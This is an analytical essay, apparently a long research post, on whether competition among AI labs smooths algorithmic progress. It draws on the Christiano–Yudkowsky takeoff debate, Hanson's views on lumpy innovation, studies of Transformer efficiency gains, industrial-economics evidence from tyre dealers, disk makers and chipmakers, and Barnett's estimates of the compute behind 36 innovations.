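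The number of competitors needed to keep the gap small therefore depends on how their results are distributed. If results are evenly spread, ten labs leave a gap of 9 percent of the range, and doubling the number of labs roughly halves the gap. If results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three months of progress, five labs leave an expected gap of two months and 100 labs leave 1.1 months. Halving the standard deviation would shrink the five-lab gap slightly more than adding 95 labs would. If results follow an exponential distribution or a power law, no number of labs is enough to make the gap small.

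The effect of adding labs depends on whether a jump is measured in months of progress or, as researchers often do, as a multiple, such as a method that needs half the compute. If a trend multiplies efficiency by the same factor every year, each doubling takes the same number of months, so a power law in multiples becomes an exponential distribution in months. With the power law in the table and a trend of fourfold improvement a year, the expected gap is 4.3 months for any number of labs.

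Nobody knows which distribution fits AI research. The distributions differ most in their very best results, which are rare, so a few dozen known improvements aren't enough to tell which one fits.

### When competition does make steps smaller

Rivals can make a jump smaller if the discovery behind it comes in parts that are useful separately. Suppose a new training method has four parts, each worth three months of progress. A lab with no close rival can wait until all four work and then release a system 12 months ahead of trend. If a rival might release the first part next month, the lab has a reason to release each part as soon as it is ready, which would produce four jumps of three months. But if the parts work only in combination, the lab has nothing to release early, so adding rivals won't split the jump into smaller ones.

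Yudkowsky expected general intelligence to work only once enough pieces were in place, and he compared this threshold to the one in a chain reaction. He thought that when a "gear gets added and things start to happen", the effects might come slowly at first but would then accumulate quickly.

Christiano expected people in a large field to start investing in a new approach while it was still worse than the old one. In the comments he gave solar power, digital computers and early cars as examples. Observers then see two gradual curves cross, with faster progress afterwards. He made an exception for large private projects that don't discuss their work. Such a project might put in 20 person-years before announcing anything, so its own staff see steady progress and outsiders see a jump. He believed this was becoming rarer. But today's labs could do far more than 20 person-years of work in private,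 and whether they do depends on their reasons to release early.

One critic thought that weak early versions made a sudden change more likely. A new approach gets less money while it is worse than the old one, so more easy improvements are left when people switch. Poor cars existed for years without much effect on horse breeding, and then better cars replaced the horse. Christiano thought that the replacement was slow and that the many bad cars before the usable ones supported his view. The two accounts differ on how early money moves to the new approach. Competition could make it move earlier, because investors who fear missing the new approach have a reason to fund it before it overtakes the old one.

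More effort also makes a jump smaller when it is measured in months of earlier progress, because it raises the earlier trend. Suppose the record on some test rises by one point a month, and a discovery adds 12 points. The jump equals 12 months of progress. If labs double their spending and the record rises by two points a month, the same discovery still adds 12 points but equals only six months of progress. If the extra spending also halves the time between large discoveries, people outside the labs face equally large changes in capability twice as often, and it would be odd to describe that as smoother progress.

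Averaging is a more substantial benefit, because good and bad luck partly cancel when a year's progress is the sum of many unrelated improvements. With four improvements a year whose sizes follow an exponential distribution, the yearly total typically varies by about half its average. With 100 such improvements, it varies by about a tenth. A single lab with 100 successful projects benefits as much as 100 small firms that share their results, because the effect depends on the number of projects rather than the number of firms. Averaging fails when one improvement can outweigh all the others combined, and how often that happens in AI is an empirical question.

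### How lumpy is innovation?

The economist Robin Hanson, who has long argued against Yudkowsky's view of takeoff, made lumpiness central to the debate. *Lumpiness*, a wiki entry on his use of the word, quotes him as calling innovations lumpy when their "gain relative to effort varies over a wide range". He thinks very large lumps are rare. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he summarises the research on innovation as showing that most of it consists of many small advances, with occasional bigger ones. He adds that academic progress, measured by citations, is not lumpy in any field.

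In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson wrote that he would change his mind if citations in recent machine learning research turned out to be unusually lumpy, since larger developments attract more citations. This is a fair test of whether AI is an unusual field, but a weaker test of how large its discoveries are. Companies have strong reasons to keep their most valuable methods secret, and a secret method would get no citations even if it doubled a lab's efficiency.

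His later essay *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) lists three things that a sudden takeover by one AI project would require: a very lumpy advance, a technology that broadly improves abilities, and a powerful technology that one project keeps secret for a long time. He regards each as quite rare. If each had a one in ten chance and they were independent, all three would occur together in one case in a thousand. A reader objected that the first two are probably related, since an AI able to improve itself would quickly improve many abilities. If those two always occurred together, the chance would be one in a hundred.

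Some AI research fits Hanson's view well. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, participants cut the training time 15-fold with 21 changes. The changes affected nearly every part of the system, including the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model during training), the architecture and the version of the software library. If they had all contributed equally, each would have saved about 12 percent of the remaining time. But the contest started from an existing kind of model and a fixed goal, so it is good evidence about how people refine an approach rather than about how often a better one appears.

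### The Transformer's share of progress

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that progress was much lumpier over the field's longer history. They tried to find the sources of an earlier estimated gain, in which better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern language model, replaced its improved components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most individual changes made less than a twofold difference. All the tested changes together, including the model's basic design, made it 7.9 times more efficient than an older model, far below the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate effects. Small improvements partly overlap, so having many of them helps less than one would expect from their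 number.

The researchers then compared two designs, the LSTM and the Transformer, at several sizes. The older LSTM processes text one piece at a time. The Transformer, published in 2017, can process a whole passage in parallel and became the basis of modern language models. Its advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the training runs of 2023 and estimate that switching to an early Transformer made training 352 times more efficient. They estimate that a better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted contributed a factor of 2.6.

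These factors multiply to about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compared them on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the Transformer accounts for 72 percent of the total and the two largest changes account for 88 percent. The researchers concluded that algorithmic progress looks "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest". Christiano had guessed in the 2021 comments that big jumps account for only about 10 percent of progress on algorithms that people care about, also on a logarithmic scale.

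The exact shares are uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the researchers extrapolated from there to training runs of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. They didn't test improvements in data, and the study stops in 2023, before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their total is also about 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate. But even if many small improvements made up all of that difference, the Transformer would still account for about 59 percent of the gain.

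A large idea doesn't have to cause a large jump, though. Other researchers had introduced attention, the Transformer's key mechanism, about three years earlier, and the 2017 design combined it with several other ideas. On a graph of the best language models' performance over time, the Transformer's arrival looks more like a possible change of slope than a sudden break. Its efficiency gain was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017 and several hundredfold at those of 2023, so labs got part of the gain gradually as they built larger models.

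### Jumps that a lab could make today

Recent improvements seem to vary widely in size. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that every frontier company regularly finds ways to get the same result from less compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes him describing frequent gains of about 1.2-fold, occasional gains of about twofold, and once in a while a gain of about tenfold. He guessed that together they improved efficiency about fourfold a year.

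Converting these gains into months of progress also requires counting the growth in compute, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 4.1-fold a year for notable models. Combined with Amodei's fourfold gain, that makes a trend of about 16-fold a year. A 1.2-fold improvement is then worth about three weeks, a twofold improvement three months and a tenfold improvement ten months. The post argues that Amodei's figure is too high, partly because it may count some gains from new hardware as gains from algorithms. It puts improvements in the core training method at about 30 percent a year since 2018. On that slower trend, a tenfold improvement would be worth about 16 or 17 months. On either trend, one of the rare large gains in Amodei's list would be a big jump if a lab found it all at once and applied it to its best model. Nothing in his list suggests that having several rivals has eliminated such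 gains.

The post also checks its view against nanochat, a small model that matches the performance of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less, seven years later. The post's rough guess is that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of six, better training algorithms five, adjustments to the particular setup 2.5 and better data eight. No single source dominates, unlike in the period that includes the Transformer. However, this breakdown is only a plausible explanation that fits the total, and each factor may combine large and small discoveries.

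First reports can also make a step look larger than it is. During the 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that had learned Atari games from 100,000 frames of play. DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million frames, so the improvement could have been as large as 2,000-fold. But MuZero had reached a higher level of play with that training, and a better comparison put the gain at about fourfold. Yudkowsky agreed that fourfold over two years was a normal speed for software. DeepMind then published similar results, so EfficientZero's creators had not pulled far ahead.

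Yudkowsky conceded the point but added that a field with sudden jumps still looks smooth almost all the time. In such a world, Christiano would be right in most weeks, and Yudkowsky would make up for it when a jump came, once every year or two. Any short record can miss such jumps. If large jumps came at random once every five years on average, a two-year period would contain none about two-thirds of the time.

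Smooth progress within one approach may also be a poor guide to how the next one will arrive. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* takes the history of language models as weak evidence that researchers quickly get close to the best possible efficiency once they know what they are trying to build. There are few past changes of approach to check this against. If it is true, a new approach could go from poor to nearly as good as it will get in a short time, with few intermediate versions for rivals to release. Christiano would reply that in a field with this much money, people would notice and fund the new approach while it was still poor.

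Noticing a valuable idea may be harder than he assumed. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an improvement whose value grows with scale can look modest in a small experiment, and might even make a small model worse. They estimate that all the algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 may have made training only about 20 times more efficient at 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with thousands of times at the scale of a large training run. Many groups could think of the next such idea and drop it after a disappointing test. Perhaps only the labs that can afford to try it at large scale would recognise its value.

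## What happened in other industries with only a few rivals?

In the industries economists have studied most closely, most of the effect of competition comes from the first three to five firms. However, the studies measure prices, patents and how often firms innovate, not the size of individual advances. In chipmaking, whose costs most resemble those of AI, progress has been steady and some leads have lasted for years.

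### When another competitor stops mattering

Markets with two firms usually differ from markets with five in many other ways, so a simple comparison can mislead. In *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets* (1991), Bresnahan and Reiss reduced this problem by comparing the numbers of doctors, dentists, druggists, plumbers and tyre dealers in 202 small, isolated American towns. Each town was at least 20 miles from the nearest town of 1,000 people and far from any large city.

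They couldn't see the firms' profits, so they estimated how many people it took to support each number of firms. A lone tyre dealer needed a town of about 500 people. If a second dealer had the same costs and charged the same prices, 1,000 people would support both. But if the two undercut each other, each would earn less per customer and need more customers to cover its fixed costs. In one version of the estimates, each of two dealers needed 1.85 times as many people as a lone dealer, so a town needed about 1,850 people to support both.

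The table gives this ratio for each further firm. A ratio of 1 means that the newcomer left competition unchanged.

| Trade | Second firm | Third firm | Fourth firm | Fifth firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.98 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Dentists | 1.76 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Tyre dealers | 1.85 | 1.28 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Plumbers | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.96 |

Bresnahan and Reiss concluded that, in markets with up to five firms, almost all the change in competition came when the second and third firms entered. The figures for the second firm are the least reliable. A ratio above 1 can also result from the newcomer having higher costs. In later work on the method, Grant, Kesternich and colleagues treat changes in the ratio as a sign of changing competition only from the third entrant onwards.

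As a separate check, the researchers telephoned 165 tyre dealers and asked the price of a common size. Prices did not differ clearly between towns with one dealer and towns with two. They were lower in towns with three dealers, and stayed at about that level with four or five. After adjusting for quality and local wages, tyres cost about 8 percent less with five dealers than with one. They cost another 20 percent less in the southern San Francisco Bay Area, where there were many dealers. Prices therefore level off between three and five dealers, then start falling again somewhere beyond five.

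New-car dealers didn't fit the pattern, because the fourth dealer in a town made a large difference. It was usually the town's second General Motors dealer, so it competed directly with the first. Similar rivals put more pressure on each other's prices. But in a search for discoveries, similarity makes an extra rival less useful, since two labs that try the same ideas find little more than one would.

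All of this is about pricing. The dentists and tyre dealers weren't trying to discover anything, so the study can help explain how hard a few AI labs compete for customers, but not how large their discoveries will be.

### From a dozen hard disk makers to three

Hard disk drives provide a better comparison, because their makers had to keep improving the technology. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) studies the industry from 1996 to 2016, as about a dozen manufacturers became three, mostly through mergers. The industry's Herfindahl–Hirschman index rose from 2,459 in 2011, equivalent to about four equal firms, to 3,832 in 2013, equivalent to fewer than three. The five AI developers with known compute have an index of about 2,220, roughly the same as disk makers had before their last round of mergers.

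Mergers and major innovations are too rare for a simple statistical comparison, so Igami and Uetake modelled the industry as a game. In each period, one randomly chosen firm can invest in better technology, buy a rival, leave the industry or carry on as before. Every firm anticipates what the others will do. The researchers estimated each firm's profits from sales and market shares, then worked out which costs of innovating and merging would best explain the firms' actual choices.

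One study found that firms' incentive to innovate rises as a monopoly gains competitors, then levels off. In a summary for the LSE Business Review, the researchers wrote that the leveling off starts at four or five firms. A monopolist has little reason to improve a product that already sells. With two to four firms, a better product wins customers from rivals. With more firms than that, a strong firm hardly cares whether its thirteenth competitor survives, and a weak one expects to leave the industry before an investment pays off.

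Igami and Uetake then simulated the industry under different merger rules. With no limit on mergers, the industry had 5.8 firms on average and made 45 innovations. When regulators blocked mergers once three firms were left, these figures rose to 6.2 firms and 49 innovations. Blocking mergers once six firms were left raised the figures only slightly more, to 6.5 and 50. Stricter rules achieved little because regulators can stop a weak firm from selling itself to a rival but can't stop it from going bankrupt. They concluded that stopping mergers at three firms was about right, although their earlier draft (Igami and Uetake 2016) had recommended stopping at five.

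The average level of the best technology differed by only about 1 percent between the loosest and strictest rules. This small difference is weaker evidence than it seems that the number of firms doesn't matter, because the rules changed the average number of firms by less than one. The simulations never compared an industry of three firms with one of twelve.

Innovation didn't collapse after the real mergers either. *Mergers and Innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2018) examines research spending, patents, new products and costs to users when five disk makers became three. Seagate, one of the three survivors, improved on all four measures, while the results for Western Digital were mixed.

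The disk studies suggest that a few rivals are enough to keep companies investing. They are less informative about jumps, because the plateau describes how willing firms are to innovate, not how far each innovation advances the technology. Disk makers also agreed on what counted as an improvement. One former executive told Igami that the disk was a "completely undifferentiated product", and buyers wanted more storage for less money. AI labs are in a similar position while they improve the same kind of model, but not if one of them finds a different approach.

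### Can there be too much competition?

Economic theory doesn't settle whether more competition leads to more innovation. Suppose a monopolist earns $8 billion a year and a new product would raise this to $10 billion. The monopolist would gain $2 billion by developing it, while a newcomer that took over the market would gain the full $10 billion. Kenneth Arrow used this kind of comparison in 1962 to argue that monopolists have less reason to innovate. But a monopolist may also innovate to keep the newcomer out. If the two would earn only $3 billion each when sharing the market, the monopolist avoids a loss of $5 billion by developing the product first, and it may outbid the newcomer for the invention.

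*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) studied 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. It measured competition by profit margins, with lower margins meaning more competition, and innovation by patents, counting patents more heavily if later patents cited them often. Patenting was highest in industries with margins of about 5 percent, and lower in industries with either more or less competition.

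They explain this by arguing that competition affects evenly matched firms and laggards differently. Two firms with equally good technology compete away each other's profits, so both have a strong reason to get ahead. A firm that has fallen behind has less reason to catch up if doing so only brings it into a price war. When competition is very intense, one firm soon pulls ahead and the other is slow to catch up. The model therefore predicts that more competition widens the average technological gap between leaders and followers, and the British data supported this.

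But the model can't show how far ahead a leader might get. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) explain in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* that it limits the lead to one step. If the leader advances again, the follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology. So the model assumes the kind of fast copying that the argument about AI needs to establish.

Later studies have reached different conclusions about the curve. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among American manufacturers. Correa Allamand and Ornaghi (2014), in *Competition and Innovation*, also used American data and found faster technological progress in more competitive markets. Correa's earlier reanalysis of the British data, *Innovation and competition* (2012), found a positive relationship up to 1982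 and none afterwards.

The statistician Andrew Gelman rechecked the upside-down U in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), replacing the original curve with one that could level off instead of having to come down. The new curve still came down, with a probability of over 99 percent. However, his model made the strong assumption that the curve has the same shape in every industry, from furniture to communications, and he warned that the result depended on this.

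Griffith, who worked on the 2005 study, and Van Reenen think the upside-down U has held up reasonably well, but that the relationship between competition and innovation is more positive than negative on average. They also describe two kinds of natural experiment with opposite results. Innovation increased after the American government broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T. But a study of prosecuted American cartels found more innovation while the cartels were operating than after the authorities suppressed them, perhaps because higher profits paid for research.

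The curve is hard to apply to AI because it measures competition by profit margins rather than the number of firms. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. An industry of a few such companies would score as more competitive than perfect competition, in which price equals cost.

### Is the threat of a newcomer enough?

A market with only one firm may still have competitive prices if others could easily enter. William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig developed this idea in a 1982 book on what they called contestable markets. Suppose one company runs the only coach service between two towns and raises fares far above its costs. A company from elsewhere can send a few coaches, undercut it, and drive them home when fares fall. If the first company expects this, it keeps fares low, and the other company has no reason to enter.

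The threat of entry is weaker when it involves sunk costs, which a newcomer couldn't get back if it left. To compete with a railway, a newcomer would have to lay track that it couldn't take elsewhere. The existing railway could wait until the track was down and then cut its fares. A newcomer that foresees this stays away, so the railway can keep its fares high.

In most of the trades that Bresnahan and Reiss studied, competition changed when new firms actually arrived, so the threat of entry evidently wasn't enough. But they couldn't separate sunk costs from other fixed costs, so their results don't show whether sunk costs were the reason.

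If its models fail, a frontier lab can recover some of its costs by renting out its chips, as SpaceX did when it let Anthropic use Colossus 1. It can't recover salaries or the compute it used on experiments, which take up most of a lab's research compute. It may also owe years of payments under its computing contracts. Entry is less risky while compute is scarce, because other companies will take over unwanted capacity. In a slump, a failed lab could be left with chips that nobody wants to rent.

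Even if entry were easy, the threat of it would do little for discovery. A company can respond to a possible competitor by cutting its prices the same day, but it can't make a discovery on demand. A company that is only thinking about entering runs no experiments, so it doesn't add to the search. A lab might still release a finished system sooner because of the threat.

### Steady progress and long leads in chipmaking

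A leading chip factory cost about $31 million in the late 1960s, in 2025 prices, and now costs $20 billion or more, according to tmychow in *The Intelligence Consolidation*. Few companies could keep up. In the early 2000s, 26 manufacturers could make chips with the 130-nanometre process, but by 2020 only three could use the much finer 7-nanometre process. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has since reached about 67 percent of the world market, and tmychow considers it the only company at the frontier.

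In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky wrote that the chipmaker TSMC had "a bit of an unshared advantage", as Intel had before it, even though competitors were investing billions. Christiano had suggested that nobody cared much about overtaking TSMC because the reward was tiny compared with the sums he expected in AI. The reward is much larger now that the world spends nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres. If he was right, competitors should now be trying harder to catch up, although new factories take years to build.

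Intel's history suggests that one good product isn't enough to end a lead. IBM chose Intel's processors for its first personal computer, and within ten years Intel had 80 to 90 percent of the market. Its competitor AMD reached 25 percent in the mid-2000s but was irrelevant again by 2015. It recovered only after Intel had stagnated for about a decade.

Chips still improved steadily. Yudkowsky himself used chipmaking as an example of an industry where many small innovations add up to regular yearly gains. Such gains don't require many manufacturers, and they can continue while the leader stays years ahead.

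Christiano guessed that Nvidia would lose its advantage. He said in 2021 that its chips sold at about ten times their cost, and expected competition from chips such as Google's TPUs to erode this markup. He also expected Nvidia's shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He had already lost a similar bet over the previous year, when his other semiconductor shares rose by 50 percent and Nvidia's by 70 percent.

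He set no deadline, but he expected compute to become cheaper as the markup shrank. In early 2026, chips were scarce and rental prices rose. This is only indirect evidence about the markup, because the companies that rent out the chips may have kept the extra money.

A competitor with a good chip doesn't necessarily force prices down. When customers want more chips than the factories can make, a second supplier can sell everything it produces without undercutting the first. A high markup is therefore weak evidence of how many months ahead a company's technology is, since Nvidia could keep its pricing power after a competitor had matched its chips.

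### What carries over to AI

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that a few strong competitors are enough to keep companies investing. AI has at least five well-funded developers, which is near the number at which the incentive to innovate levelled off in the hard disk industry, but mergers could reduce that number. Igami and Uetake's review of the official record found that from 1996 to 2011, American regulators blocked none of the high-tech mergers that reduced five competitors to four, and only a third of those that reduced four to three.

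Leads may not last as long in AI as in chipmaking, because customers can change suppliers more easily. By tmychow's count, models stayed among the five most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, for an average of just over six weeks. Some of this turnover comes from labs replacing their own models, so it overstates how often customers leave one lab for another.

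Chipmaking and AI also differ in how quickly a company can use a discovery. A chipmaker with a better process has to build or refit a factory, which spreads out its progress and slows competitors that want to copy it. An AI lab can try a better training method on chips it already has, and so can its rivals once they know the method. AI could therefore have larger jumps than chipmaking but shorter leads.

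## Do universities and small labs add to the search for breakthroughs?

Finding a new method can take far less compute than using it to build a leading model. Google researchers trained the first Transformers in 2017 on a single machine with eight chips, whose combined peak speed was less than a tenth of one H100's. If most important ideas take that little compute to find, university groups and small companies can look for them too, so many more groups can search than just the frontier labs. If finding or testing ideas takes a lot of compute, the frontier labs are nearly the only ones that can do it.

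### The compute behind 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop the methods behind two strong models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both companies described their training in detail. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in these models or their predecessors, all for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. He chose methods by use rather than by citations, which excluded ideas that were merely popular. For each innovation, he added up the arithmetic operations in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware.

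The table gives five examples. The last column converts his figures into costs, using the chip rental prices and efficiencies that Denain and Wu assumed for recent training runs.

| Method | Origin | Compute in the experiments (FLOP) | Cost at recent rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | $50 to $220 |
| Rotary position embedding | Chinese company, 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | $120 to $540 |
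| FlashAttention | American universities, 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | $750 to $3,500 |
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek, 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | $190,000 to $880,000 |
| Multi-token prediction | Meta, 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | $460,000 to $2.2 million |

Multi-token prediction used the most compute of the 36 techniques, but that compute would cost less than a hundredth as much as a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

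Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or on hardware no faster than eight H100s. Each of these strict limits would have ruled out only about half of the list. The real loss would probably have been smaller, because researchers with limited compute would have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones sooner.

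A quarter of the innovations took almost no arithmetic to develop. They compute exactly the same result faster, so nobody had to train a whole model to check them. But most of them spread a training run over many chips, so their developers needed the chips. One group used hardware as fast as about 485 H100s, and few universities could have done that work.

The estimates cover only published experiments. But even if a university group tried a hundred ideas as expensive as FlashAttention before one worked, the total would be only $75,000 to $350,000 at recent rental prices, which a well-funded group could pay. Other gaps are harder to correct for. Barnett could not include the secret methods of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and he left out everything after pretraining, such as training a model to reason.

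### Where the methods came from

Universities produced seven of the 36 innovations, and companies produced the rest. Six of the seven took less than 10²¹ FLOP. Meta and DeepSeek both used one of the seven, an optimizer called AdamW that came from a German university group.

University researchers developed FlashAttention, and Meta, a rich lab, later used it for Llama 3. Attention, the Transformer's key operation, compares every piece of a text with the others. FlashAttention computes the same result while moving less data between a chip's slow and fast memory. The researchers published it in May 2022, after experiments on hardware about as fast as two and a half H100s.

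Rotary position embedding came from a company that has never been a frontier lab. It encodes word order by rotating the numbers that represent each word through an angle that depends on the word's position. Both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use it.

DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention itself. The method compresses the data a model stores about text it has already processed, so the model needs less memory to handle long documents. The experiments took about 250 times as much compute as FlashAttention's, too much for most university groups but well within the budget of a company much poorer than OpenAI.

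Multi-token prediction spread from a richer lab to a poorer one. This technique trains a model to predict several upcoming pieces of text at once instead of only the next one. Meta's researchers published it in April 2024, and by December DeepSeek had built its own version into DeepSeek-V3.

The number of useful searchers is therefore larger than the number of frontier labs, at least for the kind of improvement on Barnett's list. It is hard to say how much larger. Developers tend to cite their own colleagues, which inflates the share credited to companies like DeepSeek. But closed labs with far more compute may have found many of their best methods themselves and never published them. If so, outsiders matter less to the leading models than to these two.

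### The case that rich labs find the important ideas

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute will probably find new methods more slowly than the leaders, mainly because the experiments take a lot of compute. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so it has to be tested in larger models.

In two examples from Barnett's list, later work used more compute than the original research. A 2022 study of training with less precise, eight-bit numbers used 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and a project that applied the idea to large language models a year later used about 20 times more. When DeepSeek checked another lab's method for teaching models to fill gaps in the middle of a text, it used a third more compute than the original experiments.

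Some methods also help rich labs more than poor ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, so a lab that can afford a larger training run gains more from the same idea.

Epoch AI also points out that rich labs have produced major advances. Google and OpenAI developed modern language models based on the Transformer, the scaling laws that predict how performance improves with more compute, and the first reasoning models. All of these matter more than a typical entry on Barnett's list. But this doesn't prove that the ideas needed a rich lab's compute. The Transformer experiments would cost at most a few hundred dollars today, and Epoch AI concedes in a footnote that its examples may not have taken much compute to invent, though it still finds it telling that rich labs invented them.

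Talent may explain part of this. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. If good researchers gather at rich labs, those labs will produce many of the best ideas, including ones that cost little to develop.

Poorer labs do have one advantage in the search, because they are short of compute and have to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it. The leading labs may prefer proven methods, since a failed run at very large scale is expensive. Epoch AI mentions DeepSeek's latent attention and its reinforcement-learning method, GRPO, as products of good research taste. GRPO has a model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. It isn't on Barnett's list because it is used after pretraining.

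Epoch AI mainly asks whether a poor lab can overtake a rich one. A group with no hope of doing that can still add to the search, as the inventors of FlashAttention did. Epoch AI's argument about testing is the more serious problem for smoothing, because outsiders may propose an idea whose value only a large and expensive test would reveal.

### What universities can afford

Universities and small labs are getting more compute, but the compute that experiments need may be growing faster. On Barnett's list, the computation used to develop a new method grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. Both grew far faster than the price of computing fell. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and, excluding innovations that need almost no computation, 10²⁴ FLOP.

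Harvard's Kempner Institute has one of the strongest clusters at any university, with roughly 1,100 graphics chips. If all of them were H100s, a computation of 10²⁴ FLOP would take the whole cluster one to two and a half months. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026) reports that the university may spend $25 million on a second cluster of about the same size. Anthropic spent that much on compute about every six hours in the third quarter of 2026, although Harvard could use its chips for years.

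Governments are paying for larger shared machines. Britain's AI Research Resource began with £250 million and two supercomputers, in Cambridge and Bristol, for universities, companies and public bodies. In 2025 the government promised to make it 20 times larger by 2030 and pledged more than £1 billion for this (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*). At Barnett's central rate, the hardware used to develop a typical innovation would become about 45 times faster over the same five years, but the rate is uncertain enough that Britain might keep up.

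In September 2026, the US National Science Foundation announced an operations centre for its national AI research resource. The centre will coordinate access to computing, data and models. Demand for computing is also rising, and Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026) reports that academics are turning to the private sector for it.

Companies made more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index, cited in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026). This shows who can exploit ideas at scale, but it is poor evidence about who finds them, since the universities behind FlashAttention would get no credit for Llama 3.

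Epoch AI notes that researchers also move between richer and poorer labs in both directions, and that those who leave universities for industry gain compute, but it gives no figures. Those departures don't necessarily reduce the total research effort, because researchers can run far larger experiments at a lab. They probably reduce the variety of attempts, though, since a professor can pursue an idea that every research director in the industry has rejected.

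### An academic team overtakes DeepMind's method

A university-led team can also improve a rich lab's own method in a way the lab missed. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes EfficientZero, a program from Tsinghua University, the University of California, Berkeley and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The team tested it on 26 Atari games and gave it about two hours of play to learn each one, which is 100,000 moves or 400,000 frames of video. (Yudkowsky's figure of 100,000 frames was the number of moves.) Training on one game took about 15 hours on four graphics chips.

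Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 percent and a human tester gets 100 percent. EfficientZero averaged 194 percent across the games, compared with 70 percent for the previous best program and 56 percent for DeepMind's MuZero when it had equally little data. A few very high scores greatly raised EfficientZero's average. Its median was 109 percent, and it beat the human in 14 of the 26 games.

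The team had started from MuZero, which learns a model of a game and uses it to plan ahead. MuZero trains this model only by predicting rewards and choices, which provide little information when there is little play to learn from. The team's most important change was to also train the model to predict its own next internal description of the game and compare that with what really happened. Without this change, the average score fell to 88 percent. The team also had the program predict the total reward over the next few moves instead of its exact timing, and recalculate old estimates that had become outdated as its play improved. Removing either of these two changes lowered the average to just under 150 percent.

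Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about the result a few days after it appeared. At first Yudkowsky thought it might simply falsify Christiano's view, because DeepMind had put substantial effort into MuZero and he considered this line of research the most relevant to general intelligence. Beth Barnes, another participant, thought the main change looked obvious. She recalled people discussing it in about 2018 and couldn't see why DeepMind hadn't tried it. Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, speculated that the change might have hurt performance in board games and that DeepMind wanted one algorithm for everything.

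Christiano thought the problem had been neglected. MuZero wasn't designed to learn from so little data and had never held the record for it. The record belonged to a much smaller academic group, whose program already made similar predictions but didn't plan ahead. Combining the two methods would have been enough to beat the record, which suggested that it was easy to beat. He guessed that the field had improved about fourfold in one year, twofold in the next and fourfold with EfficientZero. If DeepMind had made a comparable effort in 2020 and failed, he would have been more surprised by EfficientZero, and would have given a new team of similar size only a 10 to 20 percent chance of making big progress.

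Yudkowsky replied that if people could neglect a promising line of research for two years in 2021, they could also neglect the one that leads to general intelligence, and a small team might then find a large gain there. Christiano agreed that his view depends on the decisive work happening in the mainstream. He expected anything close to transformative AI to attract over a thousand times as much effort as EfficientZero's field. He said he would be really surprised if the Atari paper became a crucial ingredient in, say, making robots work.

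Later results give some support to Christiano. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the method to simulated control tasks and clearly outperformed a leading rival, Dreamer V3, but its advantage over other programs narrowed as they all got more data. A gain that shrinks with scale, unlike the Transformer's, is least useful to the labs with the largest training runs. But Yudkowsky's point about neglect still holds, because DeepMind had the money, the staff and MuZero itself, and outsiders still made the improvement first. Without them, it might have gone undiscovered until some lab found it along with several other improvements.

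### Reproducing AlphaFold

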